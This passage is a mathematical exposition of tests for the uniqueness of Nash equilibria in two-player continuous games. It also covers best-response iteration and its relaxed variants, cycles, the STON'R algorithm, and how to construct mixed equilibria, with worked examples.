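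r1·[u1_x(x, y) - u1_x(x′, y′)]·(x - x′) + r2·[u2_y(x, y) - u2_y(x′, y′)]·(y - y′) < 0.

Setting y = y′ shows that u1_x strictly decreases as x increases. So each player's payoff is strictly concave in their own action, and a pure equilibrium exists.

To show that there is only one equilibrium, suppose there are two, (x, y) and (x′, y′). Player 1 can't gain by moving from x towards x′ when player 2 plays y, so u1_x(x, y)·(x - x′) ≥ 0. Player 1 also can't gain by moving from x′ towards x when player 2 plays y′, so u1_x(x′, y′)·(x - x′) ≤ 0. Subtracting the second inequality from the first shows that the first term of the sum is at least zero. The same argument applies to player 2, so the whole sum is at least zero, which contradicts the condition. This proof follows Ui (2007), *Correlated equilibrium and concave games*, and also covers equilibria at endpoints, where the derivative need not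 be zero.

Nobody wants to check an inequality for every pair of points. If the payoffs are twice continuously differentiable, it is enough that the matrix

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2r1·u1_xx | r1·u1_xy + r2·u2_xy |
| y | r1·u1_xy + r2·u2_xy | 2r2·u2_yy |

is negative definite at every (x, y). For two players with one number each, this means that u1_xx and u2_yy are negative and

(r1·u1_xy + r2·u2_xy)² < 4·r1·r2·u1_xx·u2_yy.

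With equal weights, the inequality for the family is (12y(1 - y) + 2k)² < 16. For positive k, the left side is largest at y = 0.5, where it equals (3 + 2k)², so the test succeeds only for k < 1/2, a smaller range than the contraction test covers.

Better weights close the gap. Let r1 = 1 and r2 = r. At y = 0.5 we need (3 + 2kr)² < 16r, or

3/√r + 2k√r < 4.

The left side has its minimum, 2√(6k), at r = 3/(2k), where its two terms are equal. The test therefore succeeds for k < 2/3. At k = 0.6, for example, it fails with equal weights, which give 17.64 against a limit of 16, but succeeds with r = 2.5, which gives 36 against a limit of 40.

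Weights also correct for differences in units. Suppose that in the opening example firm 1 measures its profit in cents and firm 2 in dollars. Firm 1's second derivatives become -200 and -100, while firm 2's remain -2 and -1. With equal weights the left side is 101² = 10,201 and the right side is 1,600, so the test fails, although the best responses haven't changed and their slopes are only -1/2. With a weight of 1/100 on firm 1, the test passes. The example also contradicts Cachon and Netessine's claim that contraction, in the form |u1_xy| < |u1_xx| and |u2_xy| < |u2_yy|, implies the equal-weights test, because it satisfies both inequalities but fails that test.

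They also print the two-player formula with ≤ instead of <. The strict inequality matters because the two sides are equal everywhere in the earlier game with a whole line of equilibria, so that game would pass the test with ≤.

Rosen's condition fails for every choice of constant weights if a player's payoff isn't concave in that player's own action. For example, replacing u1 in the family with 1/(1 + 10(x - 3y² + 2y³)²) leaves player 1's best responses unchanged, so the contraction test still proves uniqueness for |k| < 2/3. But the new payoff is convex in x where x is more than about 0.18 from the peak, so Rosen's condition fails.

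Ui extends the condition to weights that depend on the player's own action, which helps in some of these cases. For example, if player 1's target is f(y), the payoff x²f(y) - 2x³/3 is convex in x when x is below f(y)/2. Its derivative is -2x(x - f(y)), and multiplying by a weight of 1/x gives -2(x - f(y)), the derivative of the concave function -(x - f(y))². The action interval must start above zero to keep the weight finite.

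### Cross-partials with opposite signs

Rosen's test adds the cross-partials, so they can cancel. When k = -0.8, player 1's cross-partial lies between 0 and 3 and player 2's is -1.6. With equal weights, the left side is then at most 1.6² = 2.56, far below 16, so Rosen's test succeeds. The contraction test fails because it uses the absolute value of the product of the slopes, which reaches 1.2.

Here one curve rises and the other falls, so uniqueness was already clear. The lottery contest better shows the value of Rosen's condition, because both curves rise and then fall. If the prize is worth 1 to player 1 and 1/2 to player 2, and efforts lie between 0.01 and 1, then the slope of h at x = 0.01 is about 2.6, so h is not a contraction. But weighting the players' payoffs by 1 and 2 makes the cross-partials cancel, and each payoff is strictly concave in the player's own effort, so Rosen's condition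 holds and the equilibrium is unique.

The same cancellation works in every strategically zero-sum game. In a weighted potential game, suitable weights turn the matrix into twice the matrix of second derivatives of the potential. The test is then whether that matrix is negative definite, which would make the potential strictly concave.

Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016), in *Generalising diagonal strict concavity property for uniqueness of Nash equilibrium*, study a bidding game of this kind and find that the matrix test fails for all weights because they allow bids of zero. If player 2 bids nothing, player 1 wins everything with any positive bid, so u1 is constant apart from a linear cost term, and u1_xx is zero. They leave open whether Rosen's inequality might still hold. It can't if zero bids are allowed, since comparing the bids (1, 0) and (2, 0) gives a sum of zero for any weights.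 Their extension of the condition measures each bid relative to a chosen function of all the bids.

### Checking the slope only at the equilibria

Both tests impose conditions over a whole range of actions, but the slope of h matters only at its fixed points. If h is continuous and its slope is below 1 at every fixed point, there is exactly one pure equilibrium.

Amir and De Castro prove a version that allows some jumps. Let h be quasi-decreasing, so that it may jump down but never up, and suppose that at every fixed point x

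lim sup of (h(t) - h(x))/(t - x) as t → x is below 1.

Then h has at most one fixed point. Suppose it had two, a < b. By the slope condition, F(x) = h(x) - x is negative just to the right of a and positive just to the left of b. Since F can't jump up, it must equal zero somewhere between a and b. Just to the right of the last such zero, F is negative again, so it must equal zero once more before b, which is a contradiction.

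The result shows that there is at most one equilibrium, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. For example, the jump game meets the condition trivially, because h never jumps up and has no fixed points to check. The condition must rule out upward jumps because they can allow more than one equilibrium. In the coordination game, h equals 0 below x = 2/3 and 1 above it, so its slope is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1, yet both are equilibria.

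Ties also need a separate check. In the earlier variant of the jump game where player 2 always plays 0.5, player 1's best responses are tied at 0.2 and 0.8. A program that keeps only 0.2 produces a constant map with one fixed point and misses the equilibrium (0.8, 0.5).

Contraction clearly implies the local test. For equilibria inside the square, the weighted matrix test implies it as well. There the slope of h is u1_xy·u2_xy/(u1_xx·u2_yy), and

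4·r1·r2·u1_xy·u2_xy ≤ (r1·u1_xy + r2·u2_xy)² < 4·r1·r2·u1_xx·u2_yy,

so the slope is below 1. On the family the tests compare as follows.

| Test | Succeeds for positive k | Succeeds for negative k |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction | below 2/3 | above -2/3 |
| Rosen's matrix test, equal weights | below 1/2 | always |
| Rosen's matrix test, best weights | below 2/3 | always |
| Slope of h at every equilibrium | below 2/3 | always |

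When k = 2/3, the slope of h at the equilibrium is 1 and all four tests fail. The equilibrium is still unique, and Rosen's original inequality, which doesn't involve second derivatives, holds with weights 1 and 9/4.

We can apply the local test without finding the equilibria first. It is enough to find where the slope of h is 1 or more and show that no equilibrium lies there.

In the earlier variant, where player 2's target is 0.13 + 0.8x, the slope of h is still 4.8y(1 - y). It is at least 1 when y is between 0.296 and 0.704, which means x is between 0.207 and 0.718. F is about 0.0035 at the left end of that range and doesn't fall within it, so F has no zero there. Any equilibrium must therefore lie where the slope is below 1, and there is exactly one, near (0.979, 0.913). Contraction and Rosen's test both fail here because the product of the slopes reaches 1.2 at y = 0.5.

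### Endpoints and symmetric games

At an endpoint equilibrium, the test uses the one-sided slope of h. The equilibrium often passes the test without a calculation, because the slope is zero if either player is at an endpoint where that player's payoff has a nonzero derivative. The slope needs to be calculated only if the derivative is zero at the endpoint. At a kink inside the interval, both one-sided slopes must be below 1.

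In the earlier game with u1 = 1.1xy - x²/2 and u2 = xy - y²/2, the test holds at (1, 1), where player 1's derivative is 0.1, but fails at (0, 0), where both derivatives are zero and the slope of h is 1.1.

Setting x = y in a symmetric game and solving the resulting equation can find only symmetric equilibria. Amir and De Castro show that there is at most one symmetric equilibrium if u1_x(x, x), once zero or negative, is strictly negative for every larger x. This condition doesn't rule out asymmetric equilibria. For example, suppose each player's target is 1.5 minus twice the other's action, with squared-distance payoffs as in the family. The only symmetric equilibrium is (0.5, 0.5), but (0, 1) and (1, 0) are also equilibria.

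### What about mixed equilibria?

Cachon and Netessine write that a game with a unique pure equilibrium has no mixed ones. This is false in general. Let

u1(x, y) = x(x - 1 - y), u2(x, y) = y(x - 0.5).

Player 1's payoff is convex in x, so only 0 and 1 can be best responses. Player 1 prefers 0 if y > 0 and is indifferent between 0 and 1 if y = 0. Player 2 prefers 0 when x = 0 and 1 when x = 1. The only pure equilibrium is (0, 0). But if player 1 plays 1 with probability 1/4, say, player 2's best response is still 0 and player 1 is still indifferent, so this is a mixed equilibrium.

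The tie is not essential. Suppose two people can play matching pennies for a stake of 1 or abstain. Each gets 1 if both abstain and loses 2 if only one abstains. Abstaining together is the only pure equilibrium, but both playing and choosing heads or tails at random is also an equilibrium.

Strict concavity rules out mixed equilibria. If u1 is strictly concave in x for every y, its average over any distribution of y is also strictly concave in x, so player 1 has only one best response even to a mixed strategy. If the same holds for player 2, neither player randomizes at an equilibrium, and a unique pure equilibrium is the only equilibrium of any kind. Strict concavity of one player's payoff in that player's own action is enough if the other player has a unique best response to every single action. The first player then doesn't randomize, so the second has only one best response and doesn't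 randomize either.

Even without concavity, contraction can show that the equilibrium is the only one if each player's payoff strictly rises to a single peak and then strictly falls as that player's own action increases. Suppose player 2's equilibrium actions span an interval of length d. Player 1's best responses to them lie in an interval of length at most L1·d, and any action outside that interval gives player 1 a lower payoff than the nearest endpoint. Player 1's equilibrium actions therefore span at most L1·d, and by the same argument player 2's span at most L2·L1·d. So d ≤ q·d, where q = L1·L2 < 1, and d must be 0.

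Games that satisfy Rosen's condition also have only one correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, an outside device draws a pair of actions at random and privately recommends one to each player, and neither gains by disobeying. This result is stronger than uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium, because every mixed equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. *Correlated equilibrium and potential games* (1997) proved it for games with a smooth, strictly concave potential and compact action sets, and Ui extended it to all games that satisfy Rosen's condition. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026) characterize the games that have a single outcome even when players can let an intermediary, such as a platform or a cartel, choose for them.

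### Certifying a slope bound

The slope may be larger between grid points than at any of them, but a bound on the second derivative limits how much larger. If |h″| ≤ M and the grid spacing is d, the slope anywhere is at most the largest slope on the grid plus M·d/2.

For positive k in the family, M = 6k³, which is about 1.30 at k = 0.6. With a spacing of 0.2, the largest grid slope is 0.887 and the bound is 1.017, which is too large to prove uniqueness. A spacing of 0.1 lowers the bound to 0.9 + 0.065 = 0.965, so eleven evaluations are enough. At k = 0.66, where the true maximum slope is 0.99, we would need about 87 steps.

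If h is not available as a formula, interval arithmetic can bound -u1_xy/u1_xx on small boxes that cover the square. If the computed range of u1_xx includes zero, the division fails and the box has to be split. If u1_xx is actually zero somewhere in the box, splitting may never help.

For polynomial payoffs, one can sometimes prove a bound by writing the difference between the bound and the function as a square. In the family, 3 - u1_xy = 3 - 12y(1 - y) = 3(2y - 1)², so u1_xy never exceeds 3. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (Leon, Sakos and colleagues, 2025) automates this for Rosen's matrix test with equal weights. The method searches for sums of squares of increasing degree, and it always finds a certificate at some finite degree if the matrix is negative definite everywhere. Checking the non-strict version of the test is NP-hard in general,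 but that difficulty comes from actions with many components. Here each player's action is a single number, so there are only a few inequalities to check on a square.

### Why many starting points are not enough

A common test for uniqueness is to run a solver from many starting points, but this can miss an equilibrium even when every run returns the same answer. In the game with u1 = 1.1xy - x²/2 above, repeated best responses lead to (1, 1) from every starting point except x = 0. A million runs from random starting points would almost surely all lead to (1, 1), and the equilibrium at (0, 0) would go unfound.

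*The relationship between stability and uniqueness in models* uses index theory to show that if every equilibrium is locally stable under several common adjustment processes, there is only one. Checking stability only at the equilibria the solver has found doesn't establish uniqueness, because the solver tends to find the stable equilibria and miss the unstable ones.

Even without this bias, finitely many runs evaluate h at only finitely many points. Another continuous map could agree with h at all of them and cross the diagonal two more times in between. Only a bound on the slope rules this out. Repeated runs are still worth doing first, because finding two different equilibria proves that the equilibrium is not unique.

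## Repeated best responses: when they converge and when they cycle

The solver runs just described use the most common shortcut for finding an equilibrium, in which the players best-respond to each other in turn, so that each round replaces x with h(x). The method needs no slopes or second derivatives, but it can miss an equilibrium or cycle without converging.

### How the error changes each round

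Let x* be player 1's action at an equilibrium, and let m be the slope of h there. If x is close to x*, then

h(x) - x* = h(x) - h(x*) ≈ m(x - x*).

Each round multiplies the error by about m, so the error shrinks if |m| < 1 and grows if |m| > 1. If m is negative, the iteration lands on alternate sides of the equilibrium.

For the two firms, m = 1/4, so the error falls by three quarters each round. At the outer equilibria of the three-equilibrium game, m = 0.6, so each further decimal place of accuracy takes four or five rounds.

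At the middle equilibrium, m = 1.2. Starting from x = 0.51, the iteration reaches 0.605 after 13 rounds and then continues to 0.942. Since h is strictly increasing, only 0.5 maps to 0.5, so no other starting point lands on it. Starting points above 0.5 lead to the largest equilibrium, and those below 0.5 lead to the smallest.

When m is exactly 1, convergence can be extremely slow. In the family of games from the previous section, m equals 1 at k = 2/3. The error after n rounds is about 0.92/√n, so reducing it to 0.001 takes roughly 840,000 rounds.

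### Taking turns or moving together

If h is increasing, x keeps moving in the direction of its first step, so the sequence converges from any starting point. *Side-by-side first-price auctions with imperfect bidders* (2025) uses monotone best responses in this way to prove that two bidders who take turns responding converge to an equilibrium.

If h is decreasing, applying it twice gives an increasing map. Every second value of x then moves in one direction, so the iteration either converges to one value or ends up alternating between two.

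Some programs update both players at once, replacing (x, y) with (b1(y), b2(x)). This can fail to converge even when updating the players in turn converges. In the three-equilibrium game, simultaneous updates from (0.2, 0.8) end up alternating between (0.058, 0.854) and (0.942, 0.146). Neither pair is an equilibrium, since each combines one player's action from the smallest equilibrium with the other's from the largest.

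Simultaneous updates are guaranteed to converge under stronger conditions. *Decentralized Multi-product Pricing* (2026) proves convergence from every starting point in a market where sellers choose prices from bounded intervals and their marginal revenue satisfies a certain condition. The proof also covers best responses at the endpoints, using the derivative sign conditions given earlier.

### Cycles

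In the jump game, player 2 responds to x = 0.814 with y = 0.922, and player 1 responds to that with x = 0.174. Player 2 then chooses y = 0.290, and player 1 returns to x = 0.814. Every starting point leads to this cycle. The cycle is very stable because each full pass reduces a small deviation from it by a factor of about 500.

A cycle doesn't prove that there is no pure equilibrium. Take

u1(x, y) = -(x - 2 + 3y)², u2(x, y) = -(y - x)².

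Player 1's best response is 2 - 3y, cut off at 0 and 1, and player 2's best response is to match player 1. The only equilibrium is (0.5, 0.5), where m = -3. Starting from x = 0.51, the iteration gives 0.47, 0.59, 0.23, and then alternates between 1 and 0.

Longer cycles can occur if h changes direction. If player 1's target is 4y(1 - y) and player 2 again matches player 1, the equilibria are (0, 0) and (0.75, 0.75), where h has slopes of 4 and -2. One cycle runs through x = 0.117, 0.413 and 0.970, but from almost every starting point the sequence never settles into a cycle.

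If prices in the earlier capacity game must be multiples of 0.01, the firms undercut each other from 1 down to about 0.5. One of them then does better to return to 1 and serve the leftover customers, and the undercutting starts again. Economists call this an Edgeworth cycle. *Price equilibria with positive margins in loyal-strategic markets with discrete prices* (2025) finds such cycles numerically when the unit of price is small and no equilibrium exists. With larger units, best responses converge to an equilibrium.

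*Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) reports Wiese and Heinrich's result that, among finite games with random payoffs, the share in which best responses converge to a pure equilibrium goes to zero as the number of players or actions grows. We can infer little from this about games with continuous payoffs on an interval, where neighbouring actions earn similar amounts.

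### Games in which best responses cannot cycle

In a weighted potential game, every best response that raises a player's payoff also raises the potential, so the players can't return to an earlier pair of actions. In *Cournot tatonnement and potentials*, Kukushkin (2014) proves a more general result for two players with continuous payoffs on closed bounded intervals. If some continuous function rises with every best response that raises a player's payoff, then alternating best responses get arbitrarily close to the set of equilibria.

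The potential function only has to work on a region that best responses reach and never leave. In the two-firm game where the price can't fall below zero, the original potential works wherever total output is at most 1. If player 1 starts at any x below 1, player 2's first response puts the two outputs in that region, and the iteration converges to (1/3, 1/3).

Even when every best response raises a potential, jumps in the best responses can keep play from converging to an equilibrium. In one of Kukushkin's examples, each player chooses a number from [0, 1] or the number 2. Against any t < 1, both (1 + t)/2 and 2 are best responses, but against 1 or 2 the only best response is 2. If the players start below 1 and keep choosing the smaller best response, both actions approach 1, although the only equilibrium is (2, 2).

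### Relaxing the step

Instead of moving all the way to h(x), we can combine it with the current action:

x′ = δx + (1 - δ)h(x).

Any equilibrium action still satisfies x′ = x. Near an equilibrium,

x′ - x* = δ(x - x*) + (1 - δ)(h(x) - x*) ≈ [δ + (1 - δ)m](x - x*).

So the error factor changes from m to δ + (1 - δ)m. This factor is zero when δ = m/(m - 1), so that choice of δ cancels the error to first order.

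| Slope m | δ that cancels the error | δ that converges from nearby |
|---|---|---|
| -3 | 0.75 | between 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.6 | -1.5 | between -4 and 1 |
| 1.2 | 6 | between 1 and 11 |

A δ between 0 and 1 damps the step. In the game with m = -3, the iteration with δ = 0.75 moves from x = 1 to 0.75, 0.5625 and then exactly 0.5. With δ = 0.5 the factor is -1, and the iteration can alternate between 0.4 and 0.6 forever.

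A δ above 1 moves x away from h(x). Caruso, Ceparano and Morgan (2018), in *An Adjustment Process-based Algorithm with Error Bounds for Approximating a Nash Equilibrium*, use such a δ to make a diverging iteration converge. At the middle equilibrium of the three-equilibrium game, δ = 6 turns an error of e into 5.12e³. From x = 0.6, the next two values are 0.50512 and 0.5000007. The method converges to the middle equilibrium from any starting point strictly between the outer two.

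No single δ works near all three equilibria, because an equilibrium with m < 1 needs δ < 1 and one with m > 1 needs δ > 1. Running the iteration with values of δ both below and above 1 can therefore find equilibria that ordinary best responses miss.

### The ideal step is Newton's method

We usually don't know m before we know the equilibrium, but we can use the slope of h at the current x instead. Substituting δ = h′(x)/(h′(x) - 1) into the relaxed step gives

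x′ = x - (h(x) - x)/(h′(x) - 1).

This is Newton's method for F(x) = h(x) - x, which is why it converges quickly near an equilibrium and why the earlier search took such a large step from x = 0.25, where h′(x) was close to 1.

Two ordinary rounds are enough to estimate the slope:

m ≈ [h(h(x)) - h(x)]/[h(x) - x].

In the three-equilibrium game, two rounds of best responses starting from x = 0.1 give 0.0855 and then 0.0755. The estimated slope is 0.69, and the corrected step from x = 0.1 gives 0.0533. This is within 0.005 of the equilibrium, whereas the value after two ordinary rounds is 0.017 away.

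A small step doesn't show that x is close to an equilibrium, because a δ near 1 makes every step small. In the jump game with δ = 0.99, x eventually stays within about 0.003 of the false crossing at 0.490, where h(x) differs from x by about 0.3. As with bisection, a program should check |h(x) - x| before it stops.

### Ratio-bounded games

So far, the slope at an equilibrium has told us only what happens nearby. Caruso and colleagues give conditions under which the relaxed iteration converges from every starting point. When each player chooses a single number, their assumptions are:

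- Each payoff is twice continuously differentiable and strongly concave in the player's own action.
- The ratios |u1_xy/u1_xx| and |u2_xy/u2_yy| have finite upper bounds, whose product is λ.
- For all x, x′ and y, the ratio

u1_xy(x′, y)·u2_xy(x, y) / [u1_xx(x′, y)·u2_yy(x, y)]

lies between two constants, α and β.

With y = b2(x) and x′ = h(x), this ratio is the slope of h at x, so the slope lies between α and β. We can compute these bounds from the payoffs without first finding the best responses. They give four cases, and each range of δ excludes its endpoints.

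| Case | Equilibria | δ that converges from every start |
|---|---|---|
| λ < 1 | exactly one | from (λ² - 1)/(λ² - 2α + 1) to 1 |
| α > 1 | exactly one | from 1 to (λ² - 1)/(λ² - 2α + 1) |
| β < 1 ≤ λ | exactly one | from (λ² - 1)/(λ² - 2β + 1) to 1 |
| α ≤ 1 ≤ min(β, λ) | any number | no general guarantee |

In the first case, h is a contraction, and the range includes δ = 0, which gives ordinary best responses. In the second case, h is steeper than 1 everywhere, so the step has to move away from the best response. The third case includes games where h falls steeply and damping prevents a cycle.

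The proof compares the relaxed steps from two starting points a distance d apart. If h changes by Δ between them, the squared distance after the step is [δd + (1 - δ)Δ]². Expanding the square, using |Δ| ≤ λd, and bounding the cross term with α or β gives the ranges in the table.

These ranges are exact when h is a straight line, but otherwise they can be narrower than necessary. In one of the paper's examples, λ = 32/15 and β = -1/5, so the stated range guarantees convergence only for δ above about 0.60. But the slopes of h lie between -32/15 and -1/5, so the relaxed map is a contraction for any δ between about 0.36 and 1.

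For the fourth case, Caruso and colleagues give four counterexamples, in all of which player 2 matches player 1:

| h(x) | Equilibria on the whole real line |
|---|---|
| x - 1 | none |
| 5x/4 - cos x | three |
| x | infinitely many |
| 3x/2 - cos x | one |

In the last game, the slope of h is below 1 in some places and above 1 in others, so no δ makes the relaxed map a contraction. The iteration can still converge. With δ = 1.5, the relaxed step is x′ = 0.75x + 0.5cos x. Its slope is always positive and it has only one fixed point, so x moves steadily towards that point from any start and converges to about 1.03.

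The three-equilibrium game also belongs to the fourth case because its ratio ranges from 0 to 1.2. The published version, *Affine Relaxations of the Best Response Algorithm* (Caruso, Ceparano and Morgan, 2023), keeps the four classes.

### What a bounded interval changes

Caruso and colleagues let the players choose any real number, or more generally any point in a Hilbert space. On [0, 1], their second case can't occur as stated, because if h had a slope above 1 everywhere, h(1) - h(0) would exceed 1 and some values would fall outside the interval.

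Cutting best responses off at the endpoints can also add equilibria. Their example for the second case has payoffs

u1(x, y) = -x² + 4xy, u2(x, y) = -y² + 6xy.

On the real line, where h(x) = 6x, the only equilibrium is (0, 0), and the iteration with δ = 6/5 reaches it in one step. On [0, 1], h(x) = min{6x, 1}, so (1, 1) is also an equilibrium. Ordinary best responses lead to (1, 1) from every x above 0, while the iteration with δ = 6/5 leads to (0, 0) from every x below 1.

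A δ above 1 can also push x out of the interval. If we cut x′ off at the endpoints, 0 and 1 always become resting points, whether or not they belong to equilibria. For example, h(1) is at most 1, so at x = 1 the step away from h(1) pushes x upwards, and the cut-off returns it to 1. In the three-equilibrium game with δ = 6, the iteration from x = 0.95 gets stuck at 1, although h(1) = 0.972.

For δ between 0 and 1, however, a bounded interval helps. Borwein and Borwein (1991), in *Fixed Point Iterations for Real Functions*, prove that if h is continuous and |h′| never exceeds L, the relaxed iteration converges to a fixed point from every start whenever

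1 - δ < 2/(L + 1).

This holds even if there are several equilibria. The reason is that if a step from x overshoots a fixed point z, then

|x′ - z| ≤ [(1 - δ)(L + 1) - 1]·|x - z|,

and the factor in brackets is below 1. Successive overshoots therefore get smaller. If 1 - δ is at most 1/(L + 1), the iteration never overshoots at all.

If we don't know L, we can let 1 - δ shrink each round, for example 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, .... Borwein and Borwein show that this converges for every continuous h on a closed bounded interval, because the steps go to zero but their sum is infinite. They also show that no other closed convex set has this property. On the real line, h(x) = x + 1 is a counterexample, and on a disc, a map that rotates points around the centre can keep the iteration circling. In the jump game, where h isn't continuous, shrinking steps converge to the false crossing at 0.490.

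### Following the slope of the payoff

Computing an exact best response can be expensive. Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari (2026), in *Asymmetric Nash Seeking via Best–Response Maps*, let player 2 respond exactly while player 1 only moves a little in the direction that raises u1:

x′ = x + α·u1_x(x, b2(x)),

cut off at the endpoints. Here α is a step size. If u1 = -(x - f(y))², this becomes x′ = (1 - 2α)x + 2αh(x), which is a relaxed best response with δ = 1 - 2α.

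They prove convergence if μ > cL2, where μ is the smallest value of |u1_xx|, c is the largest value of |u1_xy|, and L2 is the steepest slope of player 2's curve. This is a bound on the product of the two slopes, as in the contraction test. With M as the largest value of |u1_xx|, the step size must satisfy

α < 2(μ - cL2)/(M + cL2)².

For the game with k = 0.6, the convergence guarantee requires α below 0.028. Ordinary best responses (α = 0.5) also converge in that game, so the requirement is much stricter than necessary in this case.

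Rabbani and colleagues also allow player 2's responses to be wrong by up to ε and show that the final error is at most a constant times ε. The same reasoning applies to ordinary best responses. With k = 0.6, each round multiplies the old error by at most 0.9 and adds at most 1.5ε, so the error ends up at no more than 15ε.

If both players follow the slopes of their payoffs, they can cycle too. *STay-ON-the-Ridge* (Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues, 2022) tests several slope-following methods on two zero-sum games with one number per player. In the first game, two standard methods end up in the same cycle from every start except the equilibrium. In the second, these two methods move towards the boundary unless they start close enough to the equilibrium.

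### First-order equilibria and STON'R

Methods that use only slopes look for a first-order equilibrium, a point where both players meet the first-order condition given earlier. Each player's payoff has zero slope in their own action, or the action is at an endpoint and the slope doesn't point into the interval. Every game with continuously differentiable payoffs has such a point. Moving each action by its slope and cutting the result off at the endpoints defines a continuous map from the square to itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this map has a fixed point, which is a first-order equilibrium.

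A local equilibrium, where no small deviation raises a player's own payoff, need not exist. *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* gives the example u1 = (x - y)², u2 = -(x - y)². Player 2 does best by matching player 1, but player 1 then gains from any small move. Every pair (x, x) is still a first-order equilibrium, even though it minimizes player 1's payoff given player 2's choice.

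A player can't gain much by deviating slightly from a first-order equilibrium. If |u1_xx| ≤ M, moving x by d raises u1 by at most Md²/2. In the jump game, where M = 2.64, moving x by 0.01 raises u1 by at most 0.00013. This bound isn't useful for distant deviations.

STON'R, the algorithm that Daskalakis and colleagues introduced for zero-sum games, follows a path instead of repeatedly adjusting both actions. It starts at (0, 0) and moves x until player 1's condition holds. It then changes y, adjusting x to keep player 1's condition true, until player 2's condition also holds. If the path reaches an edge of the square, the algorithm changes which conditions it keeps fixed. Under mild assumptions, the direction is unique at every point, and a parity argument shows that the path can't cycle. The 2026 paper extends the guarantee to non-zero-sum games with any number of players, because the proof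 uses only the slopes and doesn't assume that the payoffs add up to zero.

In the three-equilibrium game, the path runs along player 1's best-response curve from (0, 0) to the smallest equilibrium, (0.058, 0.146), and stops there without reaching the other two.

In the jump game, where repeated best responses cycle, STON'R converges, but not to an equilibrium. It first moves to x = 0.244, the lower of player 1's two payoff peaks at y = 0, and then follows that peak to (0.215, 0.306). This is one of the false equilibria found earlier, where player 1 could gain about 0.006 by switching to the higher peak.

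The missed gain can be much larger. In the first example in *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games*, both players choose from [-1, 1] and the algorithm stops at (-1, -1). Player 2's payoff against x = -1 is

-4y³ + 2y² + 5y - 1,

which is 0 at y = -1 and about 2.24 at y = 5/6. The paper correctly describes the point as only a local equilibrium. In another example, the algorithm stops at a point that isn't even that. The paper therefore suggests using STON'R as a preliminary step and then checking that each player's action is a best response. With one number per player, this takes just two maximizations, each over the player's whole action interval.

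## When the curves do not cross: solving for a mixed equilibrium

In the jump game, the methods described so far either cycle or stop at a point that isn't an equilibrium. The game has an equilibrium, but player 1 has to randomize. We can find it using a plot of the two best-response curves and one extra equation.

### One action against two

A theorem in *Equilibria of Continuous Two-Person Games* (Parthasarathy and Raghavan, 1975) covers this case. If both payoffs are continuous and player 2's payoff is concave in y, there is an equilibrium in which player 2 plays a single action and player 1 mixes over at most two.

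Suppose first that u2 is differentiable and strictly concave in y. A mixed equilibrium exists because the payoffs are continuous. Player 2's expected payoff against player 1's equilibrium strategy is also strictly concave in y, so player 2 plays a single action y\*. Player 1 may mix many actions, each of which is a best response to y\*.

If y\* lies strictly between 0 and 1, player 2's expected payoff has zero slope there. That slope is the average of u2_y(x, y\*) over player 1's mix, where u2_y is the derivative of u2 with respect to y. So the mix must include an action a with u2_y(a, y\*) ≤ 0 and an action b with u2_y(b, y\*) ≥ 0. Player 1 can drop all other actions and weight a and b so that the average is still zero. Since player 2's payoff is concave, zero slope keeps y\* optimal, and the new pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

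If y\* = 0, the average slope is at most zero, so player 1 can keep a single action whose slope is at most zero, and the equilibrium is pure. The same argument works at y\* = 1.

Parthasarathy and Raghavan's proof doesn't need derivatives. For each action x in player 1's mix, player 2's loss from moving from y\* to y is a convex function of y. For every y, at least one of these losses is zero or more, because otherwise player 2 would gain by moving to y. By a 1950 theorem of Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley, some weighted average of two of these functions is then never negative. Player 1 plays the two corresponding actions with these weights as probabilities. If u2 is concave but not strictly concave, Parthasarathy and Raghavan approximate it by strictly concave payoffs and take a limit.

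### From the drawing to the probabilities

The theorem gives a procedure for any game in which player 2's payoff is concave in y and the curves don't cross:

1. Find each y\* at which player 1's curve jumps, and the two actions a and b that tie there.
2. Compute s(a) = u2_y(a, y\*) and s(b) = u2_y(b, y\*). If they have the same sign, this jump gives no equilibrium.
3. If they have opposite signs, play b with probability s(a)/(s(a) - s(b)) and a otherwise.

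The signs differ when player 2's best responses to a and b lie on opposite sides of y\*, so player 2's curve passes through the gap. If more than two actions tie, we test them in pairs. If player 1 has the concave payoff, we swap the players' roles.

In the jump game, player 1's curve jumps at y\* = 0.5, where 0.2 and 0.8 tie. The slope of player 2's payoff is -2(y - 0.26 - x²), so

s(0.2) = -0.4, s(0.8) = 0.8.

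Player 1 therefore plays 0.8 with probability -0.4/(-0.4 - 0.8) = 1/3 and 0.2 with probability 2/3, while player 2 plays 0.5.

To verify this, recall that 0.2 and 0.8 are both best responses to y = 0.5, with a payoff of 0, so player 1 is willing to randomize between them. Against player 1's mix, player 2 receives

-(1/3)(y - 0.9)² - (2/3)(y - 0.3)² = -(y - 0.5)² - 0.08,

which is largest at y = 0.5. Both regrets are zero, and the payoffs are 0 for player 1 and -0.08 for player 2.

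This is the game's only equilibrium. Player 2's payoff is strictly concave, so player 2 never randomizes in equilibrium. If player 2 played anything other than 0.5, player 1 would have a single best response and the equilibrium would be pure, which is impossible because the curves do not cross. Against 0.5, player 1's only best responses are 0.2 and 0.8, and only the probability 1/3 makes 0.5 optimal for player 2.

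We find player 1's probabilities from player 2's payoff, because they must make 0.5 player 2's best response. Player 1 would get the same payoff against 0.5 with any other probabilities, but player 2 would then move away from 0.5 and player 1 would no longer be indifferent.

The false crossing that bisection found at (0.490, 0.5) has the same y as the mixed equilibrium, so we can use it to look for that equilibrium. Player 1's average action in the mix is 0.4, but the crossing is at x ≈ 0.490 because player 2 responds to the average of x², which is 0.24 in the mix, and √0.24 ≈ 0.490. If player 2's best response were linear in x, as in the three-equilibrium game, the crossing's x would equal player 1's average action.

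### Mixes of finitely many actions

Parthasarathy and Raghavan's second theorem allows payoffs that aren't concave. If, for some n, the n-th derivative of u2 with respect to y is negative everywhere, there is an equilibrium in which each player mixes over finitely many actions. Strict concavity is the case n = 2. The payoff u2 = 2xy² - e^y satisfies the condition with n = 3, even though it is convex in y when x = 1.

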